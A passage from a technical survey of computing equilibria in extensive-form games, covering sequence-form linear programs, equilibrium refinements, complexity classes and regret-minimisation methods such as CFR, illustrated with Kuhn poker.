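plans, or seven for player 1 in Kuhn poker and 105 with a 52-card deck. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, use this bound to refine an earlier one by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, the number of endings of the game. Almost every realization plan for player 1 in Kuhn poker needs all seven plans, because averages of six corners fill at most five dimensions and there are only finitely many ways to pick six corners.

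Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. In *Finding Mixed Strategies with Small Supports in Extensive Form Games* (1996), Koller and Megiddo showed how to compute one in polynomial time from a behavioural strategy. The method builds the plans gradually and keeps the list short:

1. Start with one blank plan of weight 1.
2. Take the next information set, always dealing with earlier decisions before later ones. Replace each partial plan that allows it with one copy for every action that has positive probability there. Multiply the weight of each copy by the probability of its action.
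3. Look for new weights on the same partial plans that leave the total probability of every sequence so far unchanged. This is a system of linear equations with non-negative unknowns. If it has a solution, it has one with no more positive weights than independent equations. Discard the partial plans whose new weight is zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every information set has had its turn.

Without step 3, the list could double at every information set with two actions. Trimming the list in step 3 keeps it below the bound after each round, so the next round starts from a short list.

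For a calculation by hand, it is easier to remove one plan at a time. Choose a reduced plan that uses only sequences with positive probability. Give it the largest weight that all its sequences can supply, subtract that weight from each of them, and repeat with what is left. For example, player 1 has an optimal strategy that bets with the Jack with probability 1/4 and with the King with probability 3/4. He always checks the Queen and calls with probability 7/12. After checking, he folds the Jack and calls with the King. The method gives these four plans:

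| Jack | Queen | King | Weight | Sequence used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | check, call | bet | 1/4 | Jack: bet |
| check, fold | check, call | bet | 1/3 | Queen: check, call |
| check, fold | check, fold | bet | 1/6 | King: bet |
| check, fold | check, fold | check, call | 1/4 | all that remain |

Each time the method removes a plan, it uses up at least one sequence. Until the last step, this leaves one action fewer at some information set that the player can still reach. Player 1 starts with two actions at each of six information sets, so he can lose at most six actions before only one plan is left. The method therefore needs at most seven plans, while the product rule would use eight.

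Researchers have also used general tools for the same task. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) solves a linear program with the ellipsoid method, a polynomial-time algorithm that does not need a full list of the unknowns or constraints. This yields at most as many plans as the player has sequences, which would be 13 here. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses a 1981 algorithm by Grötschel and colleagues that writes a point in a polytope as an average of a few corners.

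### What goes wrong without perfect recall

If player 1 forgets his card after checking, then checking with the Jack, checking with the Queen and checking with the King are three sequences that all lead to the single information set where he faces a bet, so σ_I is no longer well defined.

If one kept the 13 sequences and the seven equations, the solution set would still have 27 corners, but the forgetful player has only 15 reduced plans. The other twelve corners represent plans in which he folds with one card and calls with another, which he cannot do when he does not know which card he holds.

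The division formula also fails. Suppose the player tosses a coin to choose between two plans. One is to check only with the Jack and then fold, and the other is to check only with the King and then call. For the same information set, the formula gives a calling probability of 0 if we divide by the probability of checking with the Jack, and 1 if we divide by the probability of checking with the King.

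To describe his behavioural strategies, one would have to require that he call equally often with every card, for example

x(J check, call) × x(Q check) = x(Q check, call) × x(J check).

This brings back the products of unknowns that the sequence form was meant to remove. For his normal-form strategies, the missing conditions are linear. A single plan cannot fold the Jack and call with the King after checking both, so

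x(J check, fold) + x(K check, call) ≤ 1,

and the same holds for every other pair of different cards. In this game, adding these six inequalities is enough to leave only the 15 valid corners. Larger games can require many more. Koller and Megiddo proved that lotteries over a few plans still exist for players with imperfect recall, but that finding one from the probabilities it has to reproduce is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.

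### Several discoveries of the same idea

I. V. Romanovskii was the first to use sequences to solve games, in *Reduction of a Game with Complete Memory to a Matrix Game* (1962; some references give 1961). He turned a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, which the title calls "complete memory", into a matrix game in which linear constraints restrict the players' choices. Abraham Charnes had studied this type of matrix game in 1953. The resulting linear program is proportional in size to the game tree. In 1970, E. B. Yanovskaya weakened the assumption of perfect recall. According to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers overlooked both papers until shortly before he wrote his survey.

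Reinhard Selten defined the same strategy sets and payoffs in 1988, in work on evolutionary stability. He wanted their linearity for proofs, not computation. Koller and Megiddo derived the constraints independently in *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1992), which contains the first polynomial-time algorithm for these games apart from Romanovskii's. They used sequences for only one player and kept pure plans for the other. Their linear program therefore has few unknowns but may have exponentially many inequalities, which the ellipsoid method generates as needed.

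Von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) introduced the name "sequence form" and used sequences for both players. This also removed the exponentially long list of inequalities, so an ordinary linear program could solve a zero-sum game directly from its tree.

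## Computing Nash equilibria without listing the plans

Before the sequence form, solving a game tree usually meant converting it to a table and solving that. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, call this impractical for most games because the size of the table is typically exponential in the size of the tree. Kuhn poker is small enough to convert, but the 61-node signal game described earlier would need a table with more than a million rows. The standard algorithms for tables update every entry at each step, so they soon fail as the table grows.

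### Generating plans as they are needed

In 1972, Robert Wilson found a way to run a table algorithm on a game tree without writing out the table. He used the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, which finds an equilibrium of any two-player table, zero-sum or not. A small example from von Stengel's survey shows how the algorithm moves:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| Row 2 | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |
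| Row 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |

The algorithm allows one chosen plan, here row 2, to be in use without being a best response. Player 1 begins with row 2, and player 2's best response is column 2. Against column 2, row 1 earns 6 and row 2 only 5, so player 1 shifts probability from row 2 to row 1. He stops when row 1 has probability 2/3, because both columns then give player 2 the same payoff. Player 2 then shifts probability from column 2 to column 1 until column 1 has probability 1/3, when both rows give player 1 the same payoff. Every row and column in use is now a best response, so this is an equilibrium. The table has two other equilibria, which this path does not reach.

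Ideally, only a few plans have positive probability at any point on such a path. Wilson stored only those plans, each as a list of actions. A subroutine searches the game tree to detect when another plan becomes a best response. This saves memory, but von Stengel and colleagues point out that the subroutine may have to run many times in a single step, which makes the method slow.

### A linear program the size of the tree

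Realization plans, which give the probabilities of a player's own action sequences, turn a zero-sum game into a single linear program. The derivation starts from player 1's best response to a fixed realization plan y of player 2. Each of his sequences then has a known payoff per unit of probability,

p(σ) = Σ A(σ, τ) y(τ), summed over player 2's sequences τ,

and his best response solves this program:

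```
maximise    Σ x(σ) p(σ)
subject to  x(∅) = 1
            Σ x(σ_I a) = x(σ_I)   for every I, summing over the actions a
            x(σ) ≥ 0              for every σ
```

Player 2 wants to make this maximum as small as possible. If she treats y as unknown, however, the objective contains products of her unknowns and his. The way out is the dual program. Every linear program has one, with an unknown for each constraint of the original. If the original maximises, the dual minimises, and whenever both have solutions their optimal values are equal. Here the dual has an unknown v_I for each of player 1's information sets and an unknown v₀ for the equation x(∅) = 1:

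```
minimise    v₀
subject to  v₀  ≥ p(∅) + Σ v_J        over his first information sets J
            v_I ≥ p(σ_I a) + Σ v_J    for every I and a, over the
                                      information sets J that can come next
```

At an optimum, v_I can be set to the largest of its right-hand sides. The dual therefore amounts to backward induction on player 1's own decisions, which selects the best action at each information set given the best later choices.

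The dual doesn't contain x, so we can treat y as unknown too without multiplying unknowns together. Each p(σ) is a weighted sum of the probabilities in y, and the constraints on y are also linear. Minimising v₀ over v and y together gives the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1.

In Kuhn poker, these are the four inequalities for player 1's Queen. The y entries show player 2's card and her response to his check or bet:

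```
bet:    v(Q first)      ≥ [y(J fold) + 2y(J call) + y(K fold) − 2y(K call)] / 6
check:  v(Q first)      ≥ [y(J check) − y(K check)] / 6 + v(Q facing bet)
fold:   v(Q facing bet) ≥ −[y(J bet) + y(K bet)] / 6
call:   v(Q facing bet) ≥ [2y(J bet) − 2y(K bet)] / 6
```

With the other two cards and the inequality for v₀, the program has 13 inequalities, seven equations and 20 unknowns. For a 52-card deck, it would have 314 unknowns.

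The dual of the whole program is player 1's problem of maximising the payoff he can guarantee. The two programs have the same optimal value, so the most he can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can limit him. According to von Stengel, John von Neumann and George Dantzig noted this link between zero-sum games and duality in the late 1940s.

Koller and Pfeffer built the method into Gala, a program that takes a description of a game's rules, generates the tree and computes optimal strategies. In their tests on several games, the running time grew as a small power of the tree's size.

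### The solution of Kuhn poker

The minimum of v₀ is −1/18, the value Kuhn found. After a check, player 2 always bets with a King, bets with a Jack a third of the time and never bets with a Queen. After a bet, she always calls with a King, calls with a Queen a third of the time and always folds a Jack.

The program also produces a number v_I for each of player 1's information sets. It is his best expected payoff from that point on, multiplied by the probability that the deal and player 2's choices allow him to get there. Dividing by this probability gives what he can expect once he has arrived:

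| Player 1's information set | v_I | Probability that the deal and player 2 allow it | Expected payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, first move | −1/3 | 1/3 | −$1 |
| Queen, first move | −1/9 | 1/3 | −$1/3 |
| King, first move | 7/18 | 1/3 | $7/6 |
| Jack, facing a bet | −1/6 | 1/6 | −$1 |
| Queen, facing a bet | −2/9 | 2/9 | −$1 |
| King, facing a bet | 1/9 | 1/18 | $2 |

The three values for the first move add up to −1/18. This sum omits the later values because the value of checking already includes them.

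The inequalities also show which actions player 1 can use. With the Jack, betting and checking both give −1/3, so he may mix them. The same is true of betting and checking with the King, and of folding and calling with the Queen. Betting with the Queen gives only −1/6, less than the −1/9 from checking, so he never does it.

This leaves three unknown probabilities: α for betting with the Jack, κ for betting with the King and c for calling with the Queen. Player 2's behaviour supplies two equations. She sometimes calls a bet with the Queen and sometimes folds, so both must be equally good for her:

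2α − 2κ = −(α + κ), which gives κ = 3α.

She also bets with only some of her Jacks after a check. Player 1 then holds a Queen, which he always checks, or a King, which he checks with probability 1 − 3α. Comparing her two choices gives

−1 − (1 − 3α) = (1 − 3c) − 2(1 − 3α), and hence c = α + 1/3.

These two equations give the family of optimal strategies described earlier, with α as its one free parameter. Because κ cannot exceed 1, α is at most 1/3.

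### What a faster linear program changes

Zero-sum game trees have been solvable in polynomial time for decades, but the guaranteed bound on the number of steps depended on the size of the numbers in the problem. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps may grow with the number of digits in the data as well as with the number of unknowns and constraints. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a bound on its arithmetic steps that does not depend on the number of digits.

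On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves any linear program in a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the number of unknowns and constraints. For a zero-sum tree with perfect recall, the program has a number of unknowns and constraints at most proportional to the number of nodes, so the number of steps needed to solve the game has a polynomial bound that depends only on the tree. The program's entries are payoffs multiplied by the chance probabilities along the paths. Payoffs in the billions, or chance probabilities with hundreds of decimals, make individual steps longer but do not raise this bound.

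Earlier partial results did not cover game trees in general. In 1986, Éva Tardos gave an algorithm whose number of steps depends on the digits in the constraint matrix but not on those in the rest of the program. The program above has the payoffs in its constraint matrix, so the number of steps can still depend on their digits. Dadush, Koh and colleagues removed the dependence completely in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two non-zero* (2025), but only for programs whose constraint matrix has at most two nonzero entries in every row, or at most two in every column. Even Kuhn poker is outside this class, since the inequality for betting with the Queen contains five unknowns and y(J bet) appears in five constraints.

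The normal form's linear program still has exponentially many unknowns, so the new algorithm does not make it practical to solve. The algorithm also does not apply directly to games that are not zero-sum, and a bound on its number of steps does not make it faster in practice than existing methods.

One of those methods is the simplex method, which in its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path with polynomially many edges joins any two corners. The textbook method therefore cannot be polynomial for every linear program. Huiberts sees little practical relevance, because working versions slightly change the constraints as they go, and simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time.

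*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Play in these games can return to an earlier state, so writing them as trees may produce infinitely long paths. On such a path, backward induction has no last decision to start from.

### When the payoffs do not add up to zero

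In other two-player games, player 2 cares about her own payoff and has no reason to hold player 1's down. Let B(σ, τ) be her payoff matrix and let w be the counterpart of v for her information sets. For each of player 1's sequences, let r(σ) be the amount by which the left side of its inequality exceeds the right side. This is what he loses by ending σ with its last action instead of the best one. His realization plan is a best response if every sequence he uses has no such loss:

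x(σ) r(σ) = 0 for every σ.

Each of player 2's sequences τ must satisfy y(τ) s(τ) = 0, where s(τ) is her loss, so at least one of y(τ) and s(τ) must be zero. All the other conditions are linear. A system of this kind is called a linear complementarity problem.

Adding up all these products shows what is special about zero-sum games. The total is

v₀ + w₀ − Σ x(σ) [A(σ, τ) + B(σ, τ)] y(τ).

The smallest values of v₀ and w₀ that satisfy the inequalities are the most that each player could earn against the other's current strategy. The difference between v₀ + w₀ and the players' current combined payoff is never negative, and it is zero exactly in equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, A + B is zero everywhere, so minimising this difference is a linear program. In other games, the difference usually contains products of the two players' unknowns, so it is not linear.

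Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel solved this problem in papers of 1994 and 1996 by applying an algorithm that Carlton Lemke published in 1965. Von Stengel and colleagues gave a version that is easier to interpret. The players start from any pair of strategies, which acts as a shared prior belief. Each player then responds to a mixture of the prior, with weight z, and the other's current strategy, with weight 1 − z. When z = 0, the players respond only to each other, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

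The algorithm follows a path of straight segments between these two points. At each corner, one unknown in a complementary pair reaches zero and the other may start to grow. The weight z does not always fall along the path. In the paper's worked example, it falls from 1 to 9/16, rises to 60/77 and then falls to 0. Because z can reverse direction, the path does not get stuck as local improvement methods can. Other starting points may lead to other equilibria, of which the example has at least three.

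### Sequence form against reduced normal form

Von Stengel and colleagues also tested their algorithm against its counterpart for the reduced normal form. They used the alternating games described earlier, with random whole numbers from 1 to 100 as payoffs. For each size they ran up to 100 games from 100 starting points each. The dimension in the next table is the size of the complementarity problem, and the times are averages:

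| Nodes | Dimension, reduced normal form | Dimension, sequence form | Seconds, reduced normal form | Seconds, sequence form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 31 | 14 | 28 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| 63 | 26 | 52 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| 127 | 146 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 255 | 386 | 196 | 25.4 | 6.0 |
| 511 | 33,026 | 388 | too large | 49.8 |
| 1,023 | 98,306 | 772 | too large | 464.3 |

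The reduced normal form was faster than the sequence form in small games, and about eight times as fast at 63 nodes. Each of its steps replaces a whole plan, while a step in the sequence form changes a single action. At 255 nodes, the reduced normal form still took fewer steps, about 21 on average compared with 192 for the sequence form, but each step was so slow that the sequence form was four times as fast overall.

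Doubling the size of the tree multiplied the sequence form's running time by about eight, which suggests that the time grows roughly as the cube of the tree's size. Part of this time was spent on exact arithmetic, which the algorithm needs because rounding errors can make it go wrong. Games with random payoffs may be easier to solve than carefully designed ones. Most of the equilibria in the experiments were pure or involved randomising at very few information sets.

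### PPAD

The n³ growth was observed in these games. A small linear complementarity problem can still take a long time to solve, because the path to a solution can have exponentially many segments. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed tables in which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps whichever plan it starts from.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the complexity class PPAD in 1994 for search problems with this structure. Its defining problem involves a very large collection of paths that never branch. Given any point, one can quickly compute the points before and after it, and one end of one path is known. The task is to find another end. One must exist, because a finite path with a beginning also has an end, but the only obvious way to reach it is to follow the path, which may be exponentially long. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to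 this task in polynomial time.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a table is in the class PPAD, and in 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that it is as hard as any problem in that class. No polynomial-time algorithm is known. The problem is at least as hard for trees, because any table can be written as a tree of about the same size in which each player moves once without seeing the other's move. For two-player trees with perfect recall, the problem is also in PPAD, because the sequence form allows path-following algorithms to work without building the normal form. Describing such a game by its tree instead of its table therefore does not move the problem into a harder class, even when the table would be exponentially larger.

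### Three or more players

With three players, each term of the expected payoff contains a product of three probabilities, one from each player's strategy. If the other two players' strategies are fixed, finding a player's best response is still a linear program. In an equilibrium computation, those strategies are unknown too, so the inequalities contain products of the two opponents' probabilities, and the problem is no longer a linear complementarity problem.

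A two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, but in some three-player games every equilibrium involves irrational numbers, which no algorithm can write out in full as decimals. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FixP for such cases. It covers problems whose solution is a fixed point, a point that a function maps to itself, when the function uses only basic arithmetic, maxima, minima and roots.

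The difficulty depends on the kind of approximation. Finding strategies from which no player can gain more than some small amount remains a PPAD problem for tables with any fixed number of players. Finding probabilities close to those of an exact equilibrium is a FixP problem and seems much harder, because strategies can leave almost no incentive to deviate and still be far from any equilibrium. Etessami later extended the FixP results to game trees with perfect recall.

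### Equilibria that prepare for mistakes

In the experiments on games with 1,023 nodes, 100 starting points led to about 99 different equilibria per game but only about 22 different outcomes. Many of the equilibria differed only at information sets that play never reached. A Nash equilibrium may include poor choices there, and so may a solution of the linear program for a zero-sum tree.

Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen illustrate this with a version of matching pennies. Player 1 hides a penny heads up or tails up, and player 2 wins it if she guesses which. Before she guesses, he may give her a second penny as a gift. In equilibrium he never does, both choose heads or tails with equal probability, and she wins half a penny on average. If he gives her a penny anyway, she already has more than the half penny her strategy guarantees. A solution to the linear program can therefore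 include any guess after a gift, even "always heads". Always guessing heads guarantees her one penny in total, whereas guessing heads or tails with equal probability would guarantee an average of one and a half.

Reinhard Selten's 1975 remedy is to assume that players make every possible mistake with a small probability. An equilibrium is normal-form perfect if its strategies remain best responses to some such mistakes as their probability goes to zero. Von Stengel and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds such an equilibrium whenever the starting strategies give every action a positive probability. On the last segment of the algorithm's path, the starting strategies serve as the mistakes, and their weight shrinks to zero.

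*A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to any number of players. Its method adds logarithmic terms to the payoffs to keep every sequence's probability above zero, then follows a smooth path as the weight on these terms shrinks to zero. The path converges to a normal-form perfect equilibrium, but convergence doesn't bound the path's length.

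Perfection does not rule out "always heads" in the gift game, because that guess is a best response if player 1's mistaken gifts happen mostly when the penny is heads up. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, adds the condition that worse mistakes are far less likely than milder ones. Suppose player 2 favours heads after a gift. Player 1 then loses more by making a gift when the penny is heads up, so he makes that mistake much less often, and she ought to guess tails. The same argument rules out favouring tails, so she must guess heads and tails with equal probability, which makes both mistakes equally bad for player 1.

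Miltersen and Sørensen showed how to find such strategies for zero-sum trees in polynomial time by solving a series of linear programs. In the gift game, the first program shows that player 2 can guarantee half a penny. The second maximises the least she can win on average after a gift, while keeping that guarantee. If she guesses heads with probability q, she wins 1 + q on average when the penny is heads up and 2 − q when it is tails up. The smaller of these is largest at q = 1/2.

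*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (November 2026) deals with a variant that ranks actions at each information set separately. It limits each player's probabilities to the polytope described earlier, whose corners make every action ε times as likely as the next better one. Maximising a payoff over this polytope gives the best action the largest probability and the worst one the smallest, so the ranking does not have to be known in advance. In the gift game, this variant compares giving with not giving, separately for a penny that is heads up and one that is tails up. It does not compare the two gifts with each other, the comparison that led to the even guess.

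## Learning algorithms over plans and over decisions

The linear program for a zero-sum tree is tiny compared with the normal form, but it is still too large for a real card game because a solver has to store all the constraints and work on them together. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues report in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that researchers had to shrink heads-up limit hold'em from about 10¹⁸ positions to about 10⁷ before they could solve it this way.

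Learning algorithms can handle larger games than exact methods can, but their solutions are approximate. A program starts with arbitrary strategies and plays them against each other. After each round, it shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. Each round needs at most one pass through the tree, and the program stores only a few numbers per information set. It can stop whenever the approximation is good enough.

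### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players use strategies x¹, …, xᵀ and y¹, …, yᵀ over T rounds. Player 1's average regret is

max over x of (1/T) Σ [u₁(x, yᵗ) − u₁(xᵗ, yᵗ)],

the amount per round by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what he did. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are at most ε, their average strategies x̄ and ȳ form a 2ε-equilibrium: neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching.

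*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a short proof. Let g be player 1's average payoff over the T rounds. A fixed strategy's average payoff against y¹, …, yᵀ equals its payoff against ȳ. Player 1's best response to ȳ therefore earns at most g + ε, and player 2's best response to x̄ earns at most −g + ε. So x̄ gives player 1 at least g − ε against any opponent, including ȳ, and he can gain at most 2ε by switching to another strategy. The same argument works for player 2.

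The proof relies on the payoffs adding up to zero. If their sum can differ from zero by up to δ, Gibson's bound becomes 2(ε + δ). In general games, low regret leads only to a weaker, correlated kind of equilibrium. Gibson gives a two-player example in which neither player has any regret, yet player 1's average strategy is worse than another strategy available to him, whatever player 2 does.

Regret matching is a simple way to keep regret low. For every row of a table, the player keeps a running total of how much more that row would have earned than what he played. In the next round he chooses rows with probabilities proportional to their positive totals, or arbitrarily if no total is positive. With M rows and payoffs that span a range Δ, his average regret after T rounds is at most Δ√M/√T. But in the normal form of a game tree each row is a plan, so he would need a total for every plan.

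### One update in Kuhn poker

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method of Zinkevich and colleagues, runs regret matching separately at each information set. It measures actions by their counterfactual value. For an action a at information set I,

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) uᵢ(h, a), summed over the positions h in I.

Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to h, and uᵢ(h, a) is player i's expected payoff if he takes a at h and everyone then follows their current strategies. The formula omits the player's own probability of reaching I, as if he had played to reach it. The value v(I) of the information set is the average of v(I, a) under his current action probabilities, and his regret for a in this round is v(I, a) − v(I).

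Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with equal probability. Player 1 holds the Queen, has checked and faces a bet:

| Player 2's card | Deal × her probability of betting | Fold | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −1 | +2 |
| King | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −1 | −2 |
| Counterfactual value | | −1/6 | 0 |

Since player 1 folds half the time, the information set is worth −1/12 to him. His regret is −1/12 for folding and +1/12 for calling, so he always calls here in round 2.

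If both players update at the same time, player 1 bets with every card in round 2, and player 2 would bet after every check. The two weights in the table rise to 1/6, which makes folding worth −1/3 and calling 0. Player 1 already calls, so his new regrets are −1/3 and 0, and the totals become −5/12 and 1/12. His regrets are updated even though he now bets with the Queen and never reaches this information set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the player's own probability is left out so that he can keep learning at information sets he has almost stopped visiting. He does stop learning at information sets that his opponent's play rules out. Player 2's three information sets after a check get no update in round 2, because player 1 never checks.

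When several totals are positive, the player mixes. With totals of 0.3 for folding and 0.1 for calling, he would fold with probability 3/4.

### Why local regrets are enough

Each information set is now a small learning problem of its own, but the equilibrium guarantee concerns regret over whole strategies. An exact relation links the two. If a player had used a pure plan s in some round instead of his current strategy, he would have gained

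Σ [v(I, s(I)) − v(I)], summed over the information sets I that s allows.

To see this, suppose the player switches from the current strategy to s in stages, starting with the first moves and leaving the later ones unchanged. The gain from this stage is the sum of the regrets for s's first moves. The player then switches the next decisions as well. Under s, the player's own moves contribute probability 1 to reaching these decisions, so their regrets count at full counterfactual weight. The process continues until no decisions are left.

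For example, suppose player 1 plans to check with the Queen and then call, without changing his play with the other cards. In round 1, his regret for checking at his first move with the Queen was −1/8 and his regret for calling later was 1/12, which sum to −1/24. A direct calculation gives the same result, because checking and calling earns 0 against the random player 2, while random play with the Queen contributes 1/24.

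Adding up the rounds, no plan can have gained more than the sum of the largest positive totals at all the information sets. Total regret is therefore small whenever every local regret is small. Combining this with the bound for regret matching, Zinkevich and colleagues show that player i's average regret is at most

Δ |ℐᵢ| √A / √T,

where A is the largest number of actions at any of his information sets. The bound grows with the number of information sets instead of the number of plans. It is also very cautious. In Kuhn poker it is about 34/√T dollars, so guaranteeing an average regret of one cent takes some 11.5 million rounds. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that CFR often converges faster in practice.

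### Averaging the strategies

The guarantee is about the players' average strategies, and the strategies of individual rounds can go on cycling. The average in question is a lottery: pick one of the T rounds at random and play the whole hand as in that round. Averaging the realization plans has the same effect, and the division formula then gives the action probabilities:

β̄(a | I) = Σ xᵗ(σ_I) βᵗ(a | I) / Σ xᵗ(σ_I), summed over the rounds t,

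where xᵗ(σ_I) is the probability that the player's own moves take him to I in round t.

Suppose player 1 has used two strategies for the Jack. In one round he checked it with probability 1/10 and would have called any bet. In another he always checked it and folded to any bet. If he plays the plain average of the entries, he checks with probability 0.55 and calls a bet half the time, so he would check and call with probability 0.275. If he instead tosses a coin between the two strategies, that probability is only 0.05. The weighted formula gives the correct calling probability, 0.1/1.1 = 1/11. Calling with the Jack costs a dollar more than folding, so against an opponent who bets after every check, player 1 loses an expected 22.5 cents more with each Jack if he plays the plain average.

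CFR thus weights regrets by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the information set, and weights the average strategy by the player's own probability of reaching it. In round 2 of the example above, player 1 updated his regrets for facing a bet with the Queen, but his strategy there added nothing to the average. The program stores two totals for each action, one for regret and one for the average. Gibson suggests halving the memory by dropping the average in games with more than two players, where no theorem favours using the average.

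*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) applies the same weighting to fictitious play, an older method in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the other's average strategy. This version works on behavioural strategies and produces the same play as the normal-form version, with work per round proportional to the size of the tree.

### Multiplicative weights over every plan

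A player can also learn over whole plans. In the multiplicative weights method, each of his N plans starts with weight 1. After each round, he multiplies each plan's weight by e^(ηg), where g is what the plan would have earned in that round and η is a small positive step size. He then draws his next plan with probability proportional to its weight.

The number of plans enters the regret bound only through its logarithm. Let G be the player's total expected payoff after T rounds and G* the total of the best plan. The sum of all weights starts at N, and a standard inequality shows that it ends no higher than N e^(ηG + η²Δ²T/8). The best plan's weight alone is e^(ηG*). Comparing logarithms gives

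G* − G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηΔ²T/8.

With the best choice of η, average regret over T rounds with N plans is at most Δ√(ln N / 2T). In Kuhn poker with 64 plans, this guarantees average regret of at most one cent after about 333,000 rounds. With a 52-card deck and about 2 × 10³¹ plans, the same guarantee takes about 5.8 million rounds, only 17 times as many, because the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of N. But the algorithm would have to update 2 × 10³¹ weights in each round.

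### Replacing the list by a recursion

*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022), by Gabriele Farina and three co-authors, removes that work without changing the strategies that the method plays. It uses reduced plans. A plan's payoff is the sum of contributions from the sequences it plays, so the plan's weight is a product with one factor b(σ) for each sequence σ it plays. This factor is e raised to η times σ's total contribution so far. The player stores one factor per sequence instead of one weight per plan.

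To turn the factors into probabilities, he needs sums over all plans. These sums are values of a function that the paper calls a kernel. Let K(I) be the total weight of all ways to fill in a reduced plan from information set I onwards. With N(I, a) again standing for the information sets that can come next after a,

K(I) = Σ b(σ_I a) ∏ K(J), summing over the actions a in A(I) and multiplying over the J in N(I, a).

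If every factor is 1, this is exactly the recursion that counts reduced plans. The probability of choosing a at I is the share of K(I) that comes from a:

β(a | I) = b(σ_I a) ∏ K(J) / K(I).

Take player 1's King after one round against the random player 2. The sequences "bet", "check", "check, fold" and "check, call" contributed 3, 1, −1 and 2 sixths of a dollar. To keep the numbers simple, choose a large η for which every sixth doubles the weight. The factors are then 8, 2, 1/2 and 4:

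```
K(King, facing a bet) = 1/2 + 4     = 4.5
K(King, first move)   = 8 + 2 × 4.5 = 17

probability of betting               = 8/17
probability of calling after a check = 4/4.5 = 8/9
```

Listing the three ways to play the King gives the same result: betting has weight 8, checking and folding has weight 2 × 1/2 = 1, and checking and calling has weight 2 × 4 = 8. With 52 cards, the player does one such calculation for each card instead of listing all 3⁵² combinations. One pass from the last decisions to the first computes every K, and a pass in the other direction gives the realization plan. Each round takes time linear in the number of the player's sequences.

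The paper also improves on the known regret bounds. In the next table, k is the largest number of sequences that a reduced plan plays, counting the empty one, and m is the number of players. The bounds are on total regret and leave out constants:

| Method | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching | k √A √T |
| CFR with multiplicative weights at each information set | k √(log A) √T |
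| Kernel method | √k √(log A) √T |
| Kernel method, optimistic version, used by all players | m k log A (log T)⁴ |

The optimistic version treats the last round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. In two-player zero-sum games, with suitable step sizes, its current strategies converge to an equilibrium, so the players do not need to average them over rounds.

In experiments on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em with three and four players, the regret of the optimistic version levelled off while that of two CFR variants kept growing. With the largest step size, however, the optimistic version diverged in three-player Leduc. Low regret does not imply a Nash equilibrium in these games. For two-player zero-sum games, the paper calls modern CFR variants the practical state of the art.

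Gatti and colleagues had earlier found a similar shortcut for replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a plan's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff relative to the average. Applying that rule directly to sequences violates the constraints on realization plans. In their example, the empty sequence no longer has probability 1 after one step. Gatti and colleagues instead assign each sequence the average payoff of the plans that contain it, weighted by those plans' current shares. The population then evolves exactly as it would in the normal form, but the computation uses only sequences.

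### Growing a list of plans

Double oracle keeps whole plans but hopes to need only a few of them, much as Wilson did in 1972. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2003. Each player starts with one plan, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find an equilibrium of the small table that contains only the listed plans.
2. For each player, compute a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, choosing from all plans of the full game.
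3. If neither best response gains anything, stop. Otherwise, add both to the lists.

The double oracle algorithm stops at an equilibrium of the full game. For games too large to search exactly, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the exact best responses with approximate ones that a program learns by trial and error. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, cite PSRO's success in StarCraft and in Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game. They report that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough for strong play.

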